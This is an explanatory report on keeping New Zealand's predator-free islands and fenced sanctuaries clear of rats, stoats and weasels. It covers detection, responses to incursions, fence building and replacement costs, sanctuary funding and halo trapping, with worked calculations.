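The cheapest option is surveillance alone when a newcomer does little harm at first, or quarantine alone when even a brief incursion is costly. Paying for both is never cheapest here, because each measure leaves less damage for the other to prevent. Quarantine also becomes better value as a pest becomes harder to eradicate.

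Moore, Rout and colleagues (2009), in *Preventing pest invasion on islands*, applied their model to ship rats on Barrow Island, off Western Australia. The model favoured surveillance, whereas the island's managers spent heavily on quarantine. The researchers suggest that the managers were averse to risk, and that some environmental and social costs are hard to estimate. One of the researchers worked for Chevron, which runs a gas project on the island and so had a financial interest in how much quarantine it needed.

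The managers' caution may have been reasonable. Minimising the average cost makes sense for losses that people can repair, but not for the extinction of a species. The result also depends on how well surveillance works, and surveillance in the release experiments missed about half the rats for at least two weeks.

Another reason for New Zealand's managers to pay for both quarantine and detection is that different predators arrive in different ways. Mice reach islands in supplies and are hard to eradicate, which favours quarantine. Norway rats can swim to nearshore islands, where bag checks won't stop them. Quarantine doesn't stop a swimming stoat either, and even early detection may come too late because a single litter of stoats can wipe out a bird population.

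A later model, by Rout, Moore and colleagues (2011) in *Allocating biosecurity resources between*, adds the option of eradicating a pest that has already spread. They found that giving up is sometimes cheaper than trying to eradicate a widespread pest. While the pest is absent, money is better spent on preventing its arrival or looking for it.

### Cameras and traps that use AI

Researchers were already automating detection by 2008. Some had built a tunnel that could weigh an animal, photograph it and dispense poison, and others were using computers to tell species apart by their footprints.

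The New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) announced $3.9 million over three years for Predator Free Dunedin, which will trial AI-enabled traps, improved detection and new rapid-response technology. The announcement gives no figures for how well the traps work.

AI could help most by shortening the time between a photograph and a response. With checks every four to five weeks, as in Wellington's thinned network, a photograph of a rat could go unseen for a month. If the camera recognised the rat and sent an alert, staff could come the next day.

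False alarms could use up much of the time saved. Suppose 100 cameras each take 20 photographs a night, nearly all of birds, insects and mice. If the software mistakes one photograph in 1,000 for a rat, staff will get two false alarms a night, or about 730 a year, while Ulva gets roughly one real rat a year. Staff could dismiss most false alarms by looking at the picture, but they would have to do so every day.

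Better software also can't find a rat that never passes a camera. If half of all intruders pass one and the software recognises 90% of those, the system detects 45% of intruders. Perfect software would raise that only to 50%. On a small island, managers could measure the whole system by releasing radio-collared rats, one at a time, and counting how many it detects. Russell and colleagues suggest considering such releases on islands that have high conservation value or that rats regularly reinvade.

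## What happens once an intruder is found?

Staff treat removing an intruder as a small-scale clearance, because one missed animal can undo the work. They confirm the sighting, work out how many intruders there are and whether they can breed, protect the most vulnerable wildlife, and set traps. If the traps fail, they bring in dogs or poison. Finally, they decide when it is safe to stop looking.

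Russell and colleagues found that responding to rats on New Zealand islands with traps or poison prevented a reinvasion in 85% of cases.

### Confirming the sighting

A dead rat in a trap is clear evidence, but many reports begin with a glimpse or a few droppings. Roberts and Broome advise staff to interview the witness as soon as possible and to ask open questions, such as what the animal looked like. Asking whether its tail had a black tip would tell the witness what a stoat looks like. Staff should collect every dropping, even if there are 24, and send them by courier, since a decision to spend thousands of dollars may depend on them. They should also record vague sightings, because several from the same area may be convincing together.

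Technical advisers then recommend responding, gathering more evidence or not responding. Under the Department of Conservation's *Incursion response flow charts* (2019), managers who decide against a response may still increase surveillance. If they decide to respond, they appoint an incident controller and three or four specialist advisers.

Managers sometimes act on an unconfirmed sighting. In January 2019 somebody reported two stoats crossing a road on Great Barrier Island, which was thought to have none. Young stoats leave home at that time of year, and the report prompted an immediate response, according to the NZ Herald.

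Sometimes the first evidence of an intruder is a dead bird. The Department of Conservation's *Stoat incursion response underway on pest free Motutapu Island* (2021) describes a shore plover found dead in its nest in late 2020. DNA and a pathology report showed that a stoat had killed it. By the time the department announced its response in January, two more plovers had died.

### Why a pregnant female is more urgent than a male

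A lone male can kill wildlife but can't start a population. However long he takes to catch, staff are still looking for one animal, so they can focus on a few good traps and avoid using poison. A pregnant female is more urgent because staff may soon have to find her young as well, which justifies searching more widely and deciding sooner whether to use poison. DNA from droppings can reveal an intruder's sex, and sometimes whether there is more than one animal.

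A simple calculation illustrates the deadline for rats. Suppose a pregnant female has five young, a typical litter for a ship rat, soon after she arrives. Her daughters first give birth at four months old, and every adult female then has five young every two months. Suppose also that half the young are female and none die. The mother has no new mate until her sons mature, so the population stays at six for four months. Once later generations are breeding, it doubles in slightly less than two months.

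The last column of the table shows the chance that one check of the refuge's devices detects at least one rat, if each rat independently has a 5% chance of leaving a sign.

| Months after the first litter | Rats | Chance that one check detects any |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6 | 26% |
| 4 | 24 | 71% |
| 6 | 41 | 88% |
| 8 | 102 | More than 99% |
| 12 | 465 | Almost certain |

With monthly checks, staff have four chances to find the family while it has six rats. There is a 29% chance that all four checks miss it. If each rat had a 10% chance of leaving a sign before each check, the chance of missing the family would fall to 8%.

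A growing population becomes easier to detect but harder to remove. A response that killed 95% of the rats at eight months would leave five, almost as many as in the first family. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a lone male, he has about an even chance of going unnoticed for a year, but there is still only one rat to remove.

Some rats would die, and rats seldom breed in winter, so most populations would grow more slowly than this. Members of a family share a nest and may all avoid the same devices, which would make them harder to detect than the table suggests.

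Since nearly every adult female stoat is pregnant, managers who can't rule out a female have to assume that a litter is coming.

### Orokonui: the birds that could not wait

Even an intruder that never breeds can wipe out a vulnerable species. Elton Smith has managed operations at Orokonui, a fenced sanctuary near Dunedin, since 2006. In *Fine line between sanctuary and slaughter*, he describes how snow froze on top of the fence in 2015, slid down and formed kilometres of ice bridge. Staff think this is one way stoats got in.

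At least four stoats entered that year, and one lived in the sanctuary for about ten months. The sanctuary had about 46 tīeke in February 2015, and all of them were gone within a few months. Several breeding female kākā, a large forest parrot, disappeared too. Staff tried experimental traps and lures for months before they ended the incursion with the help of a dog trained to find stoats and what Smith calls "some very good luck".

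If the tīeke disappeared over three months, the sanctuary lost about one every two days, and catching the stoats after six weeks would have saved only about half the birds. Smith says incursions generally do little damage if staff find and deal with the intruder quickly. A brief rat incursion at Orokonui later cost close to $10,000 in staff time, equipment and dog teams.

Managers can sometimes protect vulnerable animals by moving them, if they have somewhere safe to put them. Otherwise the main protection is responding quickly, and delays can occur even after a device has detected the intruder. In July 2025 a trail camera photographed a stoat on Blumine Island in the Marlborough Sounds. The island has tīeke and other vulnerable birds, but staff didn't learn of the stoat until they reviewed the month's photographs in mid-August, according to 1News' *Stoat that swam to predator-free island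 has stay cut short* (2025). A trap later caught the stoat.

### Traps first, then dogs and poison

For rodents, Roberts and Broome prefer using a trained dog to find the invaded area, then spreading fresh poison bait widely around it, over the whole island if necessary. Spreading bait this way can kill native animals and needs legal permission, so staff often start with the traps and bait stations already on the island, which are Roberts and Broome's second choice.

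Russell and colleagues advise searching at least a kilometre in every direction from the first sign. A full circle of that radius is 314 hectares, which is larger than Ulva Island.

In their review, traps succeeded in 65% of the cases where staff used them. Poison produced a body in only 36%. Its success rate rises to 71% if finding no further sign of the intruder counts as success, but a rat that has learned to avoid devices also leaves little sign.

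Poison doesn't always work where traps have failed. In February 2023 staff found a dead Norway rat in a trap on Ulva. Traps then failed to catch a breeding pair, so staff used brodifacoum pellets in late April and early May. Wilderness' *Rats outwit eradication efforts on Ulva Island* reports that the pellets failed too, most likely because the forest was full of fruit and the rats preferred food they knew.

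If the incident controller decides that a response is a lost cause, the department's procedure is to plan a new eradication.

### Chalky Island: eight months and half a million dollars

Somebody noticed stoat footprints on Chalky Island in Fiordland during a field trip on 30 August 2022. The island had been free of stoats since 1999. The Department of Conservation's *DOC responds to predator incursions on two Fiordland islands* (2022) lists kākāpō, tīeke, little spotted kiwi and the Te Kākahu skink among the animals living there.

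The Department of Conservation's *Incident Status Report Summary* (2022) describes the response to a stoat on the 514-hectare island. By late October staff had identified one male. Advisers on the threatened species saw no need for immediate protective measures, though the lizard specialists wanted action if staff couldn't catch the stoat within a reasonable time. The technical advisers recommended doing the basics well, with a good network of traps and cameras.

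Cameras recorded the stoat on 1 November and 8 December, but it stayed out of the traps. Staff at first planned to keep dogs off the island to avoid disturbing the stoat, but a dog was there by mid-December. In January the managers acknowledged that their methods had produced no result.

The organisation of the response caused problems too. The management team changed every two weeks, and each handover lost time and information. Unprocessed camera images piled up, so the technical advisers lacked the data they needed. In March managers cancelled a trip because they needed the staff to follow up reports of rats on another island. They warned that they could not respond effectively to a newly confirmed incursion anywhere else.

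By April 2023, staff were trying mirrors, recorded sounds and stoat bedding as lures. They planned to use PAPP, a stoat poison, in July, but first had to find out whether kākāpō would eat the rabbit meatballs meant to carry it. On 20 April, 233 days after the first footprints, they found a large male stoat dead in a trap.

Four days later the estimated cost so far was $222,295. Parliamentary documents reported by RNZ's Nick James later showed that the cost had reached $483,260 by the time of the capture, including the management team, staff time, dog handlers, helicopters and boats. The department spent just over $210,000 more on making sure the island was clear, installing surveillance and planning, which brought the total for one stoat to about $693,000.

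CTV News quotes Aaron Fleming, the department's regional operations director, as saying that doing nothing would have cost more. The department would have had to fly the kākāpō out at great expense, and it had nowhere else to put them. Fleming was defending the department's own spending, but fewer than 250 kākāpō were thought to remain in the wild, and the losses at Orokonui show how much damage a stoat can do.

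### Miramar: a stoat caught by volunteers

On 12 December 2023, a volunteer checking camera images from Wellington's Miramar peninsula spotted a stoat. Expert analysis indicated that it was a male and was alone. Predator Free Wellington was busy clearing predators from other suburbs, so it left the hunt to local volunteers, with help from specialists.

The volunteers checked images weekly and saw the stoat nine times in about seven months. They moved and rebaited traps every weekend but did not catch it. A dog searched the peninsula for a week but found little sign of the stoat, and its handler suspected that the stoat was only visiting. A trapping specialist then persuaded the volunteers to focus on a few traps in the best places, such as bush edges and fence lines, where a stoat can hide from hawks. They used fresh red meat and bedding from other stoats as lures.

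After 207 days and 755 hours of volunteer time, a trap baited with aged venison and male stoat bedding caught the animal. Six weeks earlier, volunteers had moved that trap several metres to a better spot. Genetic tests showed that the stoat was a young male, born in September 2023, that had arrived overland.

Predator Free Wellington's *How we caught the Miramar stoat* puts the cost of the response at 3% of the cost of an island response. The comparison is only with Chalky Island, where the response cost nearly $500,000, so 3% is about $15,000. The volunteers' time would be worth about $19,000 more at $25 an hour. Even if the 3% includes none of that time, the total would be only about 7% of Chalky's.

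The two responses took a similar time, but Miramar's cost less. Its volunteers live near the traps, whereas Chalky's trappers needed boats or helicopters. Miramar also has no kākāpō, so waiting seven months to catch one male was less risky there.

### Zealandia: five weasels in a week

At Zealandia the difficulty was the number of intruders. After a tree fell on the fence in May 2025, staff set traps inside in case anything had entered. RNZ reported that a visitor noticed the first dead weasel on Saturday 7 June. The traps had killed four by Tuesday, and the final count was five.

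Earlier incursions had involved single weasels. In 2018 Zealandia set about 110 traps, baited with rabbit meat and eggs, to catch one weasel. With five animals, it was much harder to assume that the latest one caught was the last. Weasels are also light enough to escape traps that would kill a rat or stoat, so staff have to make the triggers very sensitive.

Most of the sanctuary's birds were not breeding in June, so few eggs and chicks were at risk. Staff and volunteers spent hundreds of hours on the response. Finally, a dog trained to find mustelids searched key parts of the valley for two days and found no weasels. By mid-August managers were confident that the valley was clear, according to RNZ's *Zealandia celebrates once again being weasel-free* (2025).

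### Deciding when to stop

Stopping the search too early can leave an animal behind, while continuing too long uses people and dogs that other refuges may need. On Chalky, managers agreed to wind down after three clear dog searches, about six weeks apart, provided traps and cameras also found nothing.

Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance of a second stoat, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it. If the searches are independent, three that find nothing lower that chance to about 3%. Searching six weeks apart gives a stoat time to move and leave fresh sign, which makes the searches more independent. But repeated searches don't help if they all miss the same place. On South Passage, a small island near Chalky, staff halted work because they had no safe rope for the steep ground.

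That mattered because droppings from South Passage suggested there might be a second male. By July 2023 Chalky had passed its three dog searches. On South Passage, however, a dog had found more droppings, so managers scheduled further searches for August and September.

Other responses have ended sooner. In 2024 managers on Ulva stood down after just over four weeks without another detection, according to the Department of Conservation's *Ulva Island rodent free once more* (2024). In 2026 they waited about two months, but a camera recorded another rat within days after they stood down. The rat may have been a new arrival, which no rule for when to stand down can prevent.

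Russell and colleagues found ten responses that counted as successes only because nobody saw further sign of the intruder. Rats reinvaded two of the islands involved within three years, which suggests some had escaped detection.

### How much of the time is an intruder present?

Even a refuge that removes every intruder has one inside some of the time. How much of the time depends on how often intruders get in and how long each one stays.

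Let *r* be the number of incursions a year and *T* the length of each in years, from the first animal's arrival to the last one's removal. The refuge is clear at a given moment only if no incursion began during the previous *T* years. On average, *rT* incursions begin in that time. If they arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance that none began is exp(−*rT*), so the share of time with an intruder present is:

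1 − exp(−*rT*)

Zealandia has recorded 0.75 weasel incursions a year since October 2018. If each lasts two months, *rT* is 0.125, and weasels are present about 12% of the time, or 43 days a year. The table applies the formula to three of the recorded rates.

| Incursions a year | Each lasts one week | Two months | Eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (stoats on small Fiordland islands) | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
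| 0.75 (weasels at Zealandia) | 1% | 12% | 39% |
| 5 (all predators except cats at Tāwharanui) | 9% | 57% | 96% |

When the share is small, halving the length of each incursion helps about as much as halving the number of incursions. Managers can shorten incursions by finding intruders sooner or catching them faster. The Department of Conservation's *Rat detections on predator free island highlights importance of biosecurity network* (2026) reports that staff on Ulva could once have taken up to four weeks to discover a new arrival. An AI-equipped camera detected the rat in March 2026, and staff responded quickly after confirming the report.

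*T* is the average length of an incursion, and one long incursion can account for most of it. If nine out of ten incursions last two weeks and the tenth lasts two years, the average is 2.8 months, and at Zealandia's incursion rate an intruder is present 16% of the time. If all ten lasted two weeks, the figure would be 3%.

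## What does a refuge cost to hold?

Holding a refuge involves five costs: building a barrier, clearing the predators, running the site each year, responding to intruders, and replacing the barrier when it wears out. Islands need no fence, so they usually cost far less per hectare than fenced sanctuaries. Amounts are in New Zealand dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

### Islands

As of 2017, clearing an island cost about $300 a hectare, though the price varied widely. Monitoring it afterwards cost $17 to $160 a hectare a year, according to unpublished Department of Conservation figures from the same year. Ulva was at the top of that range, or about $41,000 a year for its 259 hectares. Scofield, Cullen and Wang (2011), in *Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand’s terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?*, cite a 2005 estimate of $29 a hectare for Hauturu (Little Barrier Island).

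None of these figures includes the cost of responding to intruders. The response to one stoat on Chalky Island in 2022–23 cost $693,000, enough to pay for more than eight years of surveillance there at Ulva's rate. If a stoat reached Chalky once every ten years, the expected rate for small Fiordland islands, and each response cost as much as that one, responses would average about $69,000 a year, compared with $82,000 for surveillance. A budget that covered only surveillance would leave out nearly half the expected cost, and the shortfall would appear only in years when a stoat arrived.

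### Building a fence

Fences cost roughly the same per metre, so the cost per hectare depends mainly on how much fence each hectare needs. The building costs in the table run to the end of 2006 and come from Scofield and colleagues. Zealandia's area comes from its *Help us support native wildlife*.

| Sanctuary | Fence | Area | Fence per hectare | Building cost per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
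| Riccarton Bush | 1.1 km | 7.7 ha | 143 m | $26,000 |
| Zealandia | 8.6 km | 225 ha | 38 m | $9,800 |
| Orokonui | 8.7 km | 307 ha | 28 m | $7,200 |
| Maungatautari | 47 km | 3,363 ha | 14 m | $4,200 |
| Cape Kidnappers (peninsula) | 9.5 km | 2,200 ha | 4 m | $1,100 |
| Tāwharanui (peninsula) | 2.5 km | 588 ha | 4 m | $1,000 |

These six fences cost between $180 and $300 a metre. By 2017, recent fences cost between $253 and $461 a metre. Clearing the predators costs extra.

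Larger sites need less fence per hectare because area grows faster than perimeter. The shortest fence that can enclose a given area is a circle. For an area of *A* hectares, its length in metres per hectare is:

2√(10,000π*A*) / *A* ≈ 354 / √*A*

A circular fence, the shortest possible, would need about 24 metres per hectare for a site of Zealandia's size and 6 for one of Maungatautari's. Both actual fences are longer because neither site is a circle. Maungatautari's is more than twice the minimum length, but the site is 15 times the size of Zealandia, so it still needs much less fence per hectare.

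Peninsula fences are even shorter relative to the land they protect. Onetahua Restoration's *A Shared Restoration Vision for Onetahua* describes a low, 4 km fence across the base of Farewell Spit. It is meant to protect about 2,000 hectares, so each hectare needs about two metres of fence.

Very small sites are the most expensive per hectare. Near Levin, the national transport agency spent $900,000 on a fence and lizard habitat covering four hectares beside a new highway, according to RNZ's *Native lizards protected as condition of road construction near Levin* (2025). That is $225,000 a hectare, though it includes the habitat work.

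### A building cost mistaken for a yearly one

A widely quoted figure for the cost of fences, $3,365 a hectare, is the total cost of construction, not a yearly cost. Scofield and colleagues calculated it by dividing the $24 million spent on building fences by the end of 2006 by the 7,133 hectares behind them. They compared it with the *annual* cost of controlling predators in unfenced areas, which ranged from $11 to $96 a hectare at several sites, and concluded that fences cost one to two orders of magnitude more.

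But a sanctuary pays the building cost only once in the life of a fence, which the paper estimates at 25 years. Spread over that time, $3,365 comes to about $135 a year. The paper's estimate of yearly depreciation across all the fences works out at a similar $123 a hectare.

Interest and upkeep raise the cost. If a trust borrowed the money at 5% and repaid it in equal instalments over 25 years, it would pay about $239 a hectare each year. Annual upkeep, at a published estimate of 4% of the building cost, would add another $135, for a total of about $370. On these assumptions, a fence costs roughly 4 to 34 times as much per hectare each year as control at those unfenced sites. The full building cost is 35 to 306 times the cost of one year of control.

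An earlier comparison, by Clapperton and Day in 2001, erred in the opposite direction. It recommended non-electric fences for large reserves and peninsulas, but Scofield and colleagues objected that it had not converted 25 years of costs to present values. A dollar due in 20 years costs less than a dollar due now, because money set aside today earns interest until then. Most of a fence's cost falls at the start, while trapping costs about the same every year, so ignoring interest makes trapping look too expensive.

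### Running a fenced sanctuary

Maungatautari costs $5,000 a day to run, or about $1.8 million a year, according to Te Awamutu News' *Sanctuary battles back* (2025). That is roughly $540 a hectare each year.

Brook Waimārama is a fifth of the size and costs about three times as much per hectare. Brook Waimārama Sanctuary Trust's *Annual report for the year ending 30 June 2025* (2025) records $1.69 million of spending before depreciation, including about $494,000 on a campground that the trust runs to raise money. The remaining $1.2 million, or about $1,740 a hectare, covers the visitor centre, marketing and the release of native animals as well as keeping predators out.

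The accounts list $38,224 for biosecurity and $13,007 for fencing. These figures leave out most of the labour, which is recorded as salaries or done by unpaid volunteers. Volunteers gave 25,151 hours that year, equal to about 12 full-time workers, while the trust employed the equivalent of 9.8, including campground staff. Volunteers spent nearly 8,000 of those hours detecting pests and inspecting and maintaining the fence. At $25 an hour, that work would have cost about $200,000, four times the two listed amounts combined.

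Zealandia depends on volunteers as well. It has 550 of them and receives about 140,000 visitors a year, according to Christopher Elliott's *A New Zealand ecosanctuary with a 500-year plan* (2026).

Weather damage can strain a tight budget. In May 2025, a flood at Brook Waimārama opened a hole under the fence and jammed a culvert open, and the trust raised $115,000 from the public for repairs. Storm damage at Orokonui cost $10,000, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Flood damages ecosanctuary* (2026). In March 2026, Zealandia expected February's winds to cost it tens of thousands of dollars.

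Slower damage also becomes expensive. An inspection at Tāwharanui found several sections of the fence critically damaged, and Auckland Council spent $183,000 on repairs, according to Local Matters' *Fence functional once again*.

### Replacing the fence

Maungatautari, the country's largest sanctuary, will also have the largest replacement bill. In late 2024, its chief executive, Helen Hughes, estimated that a new fence would cost about $40 million, according to Te Awamutu News' *Maunga sets $42m target*. She said that was double the original price, which implies about $20 million, but Scofield and colleagues put the building cost at $14 million.

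The new estimate works out at about $850 a metre, close to the value the Brook Waimārama trust puts on its own fence. A 2024 revaluation added $7.6 million, and the trust's accounts now list the fence at $12.1 million before depreciation, or about $840 a metre.

Zealandia has begun planning to replace its fence because the steel seams are rusting, some posts are leaning, and repairs are starting to cost more than they are worth. In RNZ's *World-renowned Zealandia fence to be replaced 25 years after being built* (2025), the sanctuary's Jo Ledington adjusted the original cost for inflation and guessed that a new fence would cost $4 million to $5 million.

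That guess, which comes to between $470 and $580 a metre, may be low. At Maungatautari's price per metre, the same fence would cost about $7.3 million. Zealandia also wants improvements, including better wind resistance, wider emergency exits and a buried skirt on the inside to stop tuatara from burrowing out. Engineers expected to finish detailed designs in September 2025, which would give a better idea of the cost, but Zealandia doesn't seem to have published a firmer price since.

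Replacing a fence is harder than building it, because the site is now full of animals that cannot survive without one. Zealandia will therefore replace its fence in sections. It planned to finish the first 100 metres by mid-2026 and speed up over the following five years. Workers cannot leave machinery beside the fence overnight, and they must clean and quarantine any equipment they take inside.

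Sanctuaries also have to plan for a disaster that destroys much of the fence at once. A major fault runs through Zealandia's lower lake, and Elliott writes that a massive earthquake could bring the fence down. Scofield and colleagues found that people running fence projects had given little thought to the cost of catastrophes.

### Saving for the next fence

A sanctuary can balance its yearly budget without saving enough to replace its fence. In 2024/25 Brook Waimārama spent only $1,190 more than it earned, before depreciation. Its fence lost about $363,000 in book value that year, which is roughly what the trust would need to set aside each year to replace it. At the end of the year, the trust had $292,000 in the bank and $410,000 in a separate foundation, while the fence was valued at $12.1 million.

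The foundation's target is $10 million, and Maungatautari's is $42 million. Hughes expects Maungatautari's fund to return $2 million a year, or about 4.8%. If the fence costs $40 million and lasts 30 years, replacing it costs an average of $1.3 million a year. That would leave about $700,000 of the annual return, which is not enough to cover the $1.8 million a year for running the sanctuary. Covering both would take a fund of about $66 million at the same rate of return.

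The fund must also keep up with inflation. A price that doubles in 20 years rises by about 3.5% a year. If the price of the fence keeps rising at that rate, the fund must earn about 8.3% a year to pay out 4.8% and still grow by 3.5%. If it earned only 4.8% and paid all of it out, the $2 million would buy half as much fence after 20 years.

Zealandia hopes this replacement will be its last, because the country may be free of predators by the time the new fence wears out. But according to the government's own plan, nobody yet knows how to achieve that. Without national eradication, Zealandia's 500-year plan to restore its forest would need 17 to 20 fences, each lasting 25 to 30 years.

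### Would traps be cheaper?

Managers can build a full fence, build a cheaper "leaky" fence that lets some predators through, or rely on traps alone. In *Pest fencing or pest trapping*, Norbury, Hutcheon and colleagues (2014) estimated the cost of each option over 50 years, discounting later costs. They adjusted each cost for how well the method reduced predator numbers, scoring a full fence at 1.0, a leaky fence at 0.9 and trapping at 0.6.

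On this measure, a full fence was the best value only for sites smaller than about one hectare, according to Predator Free NZ's *Doing the sums*. A leaky fence was best for sites of 1 to 219 hectares, and trapping for larger ones.

Trapping is expensive per hectare on small sites because people must also trap a wide buffer around them to catch incoming animals. The model uses a buffer 1,500 metres wide, one trap for every five hectares, and a maintenance cost of $300 a year per trap. If the site is a circle and the buffer has the same density of traps, a ten-hectare site needs 177 traps, which cost about $5,300 a year for each hectare protected. A 219-hectare site needs 343 traps, but the annual cost falls to about $470 a hectare.

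The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed maintenance cost and buffer size. When the researchers cut maintenance to $100 a trap, or the buffer to 500 metres, trapping became the best value for sites larger than 11 to 15 hectares.

The three options do not give the same protection. A score of 0.6 means that four in ten predators remain. Kiwi or tūī may cope with that, but tīeke would not, so trapping more hectares cannot make up for the lack of a fence. The researchers exclude species so sensitive to predators that only a full fence has adequately protected them on the mainland.

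The next table compares yearly costs per hectare. The replacement costs for the two sanctuaries assume that each fence lasts about 30 years. Maungatautari's running cost may already include some depreciation, so adding its two figures could count part of the fence twice.

| Method or site | Yearly cost per hectare | Date | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison dropped from the air, no fence | About $10 | 2015 | Fewer predators for a time |
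| Traps and bait stations, no fence | $25–$60 | 2015 | Fewer predators while the work continues |
| Island surveillance | $17–$160 | 2017 | Detection of new arrivals, but not their removal |
| Maungatautari | About $540 to run, $400 to replace the fence | 2024–25 | Near-exclusion of most predators, though not mice |
| Brook Waimārama | About $1,740 to run, $530 to replace the fence | 2024/25 | The same, plus visitor services |

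Recent government spending on unfenced land is consistent with the first row. In June 2026 the New Zealand Government announced $14.1 million for poison drops and trapping over 367,000 hectares, or about $38 a hectare. Managers usually repeat poison drops every three to five years, so the annual cost would be between $8 and $13 a hectare.

### When the money runs out

People seem more willing to pay for a new fence than for its upkeep. In 2006 the government gave $5.5 million towards Maungatautari's fence. The Department of Conservation and two local councils originally shared the running costs equally, but the department later withdrew. The sanctuary lost $300,000 from one of the department's competitive funds and $589,000 from Jobs for Nature, a temporary government employment scheme.

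In August 2024, Maungatautari's trust laid off seven of its 13 rangers. Hughes warned that year that it might have to close within six weeks. The six remaining rangers struggled to keep up with storm repairs, because trees still fell on the fence as often as before. Slower repairs give animals more time to get in.

In February 2025 the government gave the trust a one-off grant of $750,000 over three years, enough to cover 50 days a year at $5,000 a day. The trust cut its operating loss from more than $500,000 to $34,000 in the year to June 2025, which Hughes said it did "through sheer exhaustion". It also found savings, sought more grants and began selling biodiversity credits, which let buyers pay towards conservation.

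Grants are hard to win. In 2025 the department's Community Fund received 291 applications for more than $141 million in total, and gave $9.2 million to 20 groups. Brook Waimārama, one of the 20, received $351,232 over three years.

The trust also earned $753,000 from its campground in 2024/25, but about $400,000 of that was a management fee from Nelson City Council. The council also gave the trust a separate operating grant of $199,000, bringing its share of the trust's income to about 35%.

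Losing a year of funding does more harm in a fenced sanctuary than in an open forest. If trapping stops in an open forest, predators increase, but the birds have survived alongside some of them before. A fenced sanctuary may hold species, such as tīeke, that even a few predators can wipe out. Managers short of money therefore try to maintain the fence by cutting other work, as at Maungatautari, where they stopped trapping predators outside the fence.

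## Does controlling predators outside make a refuge easier to hold?

Trapping predators around a refuge leaves fewer to find a gap in the fence, which gives staff more time to close it. At Orokonui, trapping seems to have cut the number of stoats reaching the fence by about 90%. But ship rats have increased there, and they get in more often than stoats do. Some conservationists want to keep extending the area cleared of predators until refuges no longer need fences, while others would spend the money on more fences.

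### Fewer animals at each gap

The estimate for Maungatautari's 90-minute rule assumed that animals enter a gap at a constant rate. If so, the risk depends only on that rate multiplied by the time the gap is open, so removing nine in ten of the animals outside reduces the risk as much as closing the gap in a tenth of the time. After such trapping, a gap open for 15 hours would be no more dangerous than a gap open for 90 minutes was before. The table applies this to the summer estimate of a 99% chance of an entry within 24 hours.

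| Time the gap is open | Chance of an entry, no trapping outside | Chance with nine-tenths of the animals gone |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 25% | 3% |
| 6 hours | 68% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 99% | 37% |

Trapping outside helps most where staff already respond quickly. It cuts the risk to about a ninth when the response takes 90 minutes, but only to a little over a third when it takes 24 hours. The table's figures also depend on every species becoming scarcer. Rodents were the most likely animals to enter the gaps at Maungatautari, so trapping that removed only stoats would reduce the risk very little.

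### Orokonui's halo

New Zealanders call the area around a sanctuary where predators are trapped its halo. Orokonui's staff set traps along the outside of the fence in 2012 and caught more than 20 stoats a year on average. After stoats got in during 2015 and wiped out the sanctuary's tīeke, trapping spread across the surrounding farms and forest. The traps along the fence now catch only a couple of stoats a year, and Smith thinks a stoat is very unlikely to get in through a breach.

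Local landowners and conservationists started the wider effort, called the Halo Project, in 2013. It now involves more than 70 landowners and spans 55,000 hectares, according to RNZ (2024). The Otago Daily Times' *1000 mustelids eradicated* reports that 570 stoats, 325 weasels and 136 ferrets have been trapped since January 2018.

The fall in stoats trapped at the fence is close to the project's aim of removing more than 90% of the area's stoats. But a trap line counts only the stoats that enter traps, and there is no standard way to measure how many remain. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Camera trapping and occupancy models to measure residual stoat populations* reports that baited tracking tunnels failed to detect stoats when they invaded Kapiti Island. Some of Orokonui's remaining stoats may avoid traps, but trap avoidance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because young stoats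 with no experience of traps leave home every summer.

It is harder to show that fewer stoats now get through the fence. Smith lists three stoat incursions in 17 years, or about one every six years. At that rate, a sanctuary would go six years without an incursion about 37% of the time by chance. Orokonui also raised more than $200,000 in 2022 to strengthen its fence against extreme weather, so any improvement would not be due to trapping alone.

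Rotokare, a fenced sanctuary in Taranaki, runs 1,247 traps across a surrounding halo of 4,700 hectares, about one for every four hectares. The halo is meant first to protect the sanctuary. More than half of the 21,468 pests killed in the halo were rats.

### Why ship rats can increase

Smith says ship rats are clearly increasing around Orokonui, and calls this an expected result of suppressing stoats. Stoats eat rats, so fewer stoats should let more rats survive. Ecologists call this mesopredator release, meaning that a smaller predator increases after people remove a larger one.

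*Unexpected consequences of control* (2011) reports a field experiment that compared sites before and after people removed particular species, and also tracked sites left alone. Rats increased after possum removal, because possums and rats compete for food, but did not measurably increase after stoat control. Mice increased after rat removal.

The Halo Project controls both stoats and possums, so controlling either could explain Orokonui's rats. A good seed year could also have fed them. Norbury and colleagues conclude that rats' response depends on how much food there is, which makes it hard to predict at any one site.

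More rats could cancel out the fall in stoat incursions, though not the benefit to the birds. Ship rats have got into Orokonui seven times since the original clearance. Suppose that, over another 17 years, trapping cuts the expected number of stoat incursions by 90%, from 3 to 0.3, while rat incursions rise by half, from 7 to 10.5. The total would rise slightly, from 10 to 10.8. Managers of a sanctuary with tīeke would probably still accept this, because staff usually have time to catch a rat before it does much damage, unless it is a pregnant female.

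The next stage of the work could make the problem worse. The Department of Conservation says new government funding will support the removal of stoats, feral cats and possums between Port Chalmers and Orokonui, but its list does not include rats.

### Holding land without a fence

Zero Invasive Predators has developed an approach it calls "remove and protect". Staff clear a large block of mainland, use rivers and mountains to slow the predators' return, and then find and remove those that still arrive. The approach seeks elimination rather than eradication, as do the other unfenced projects that aim for zero predators.

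The company tested this in an 11,642-hectare block of the Perth River valley in South Westland. *Targeted Mop up and Robust Response Tools Can Achieve and Maintain Possum* (Cook and Mulgan, 2022) describes the results for possums. Mulgan worked for the company. Cold, fast rivers form about 19 km of the block's boundary, and permanent snow and ice protect most of the rest. The weak points are a mountain pass and a river's headwaters, where the water sometimes runs very low.

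In 2019 helicopters twice dropped 1080, a biodegradable poison, each time after two drops of harmless bait. Possum detections fell by more than 99%. Staff then searched for survivors with a dog and 142 cameras, each beside a dispenser that released a little mayonnaise every night. They caught the last probable survivor in June 2020, 11 months after the second poisoning.

Two survivors in the upper valley show why the search took so long. They seem to have roamed about 93 hectares until they found each other, and then settled near one camera. Five cameras recorded them a total of only ten times in the first nine months.

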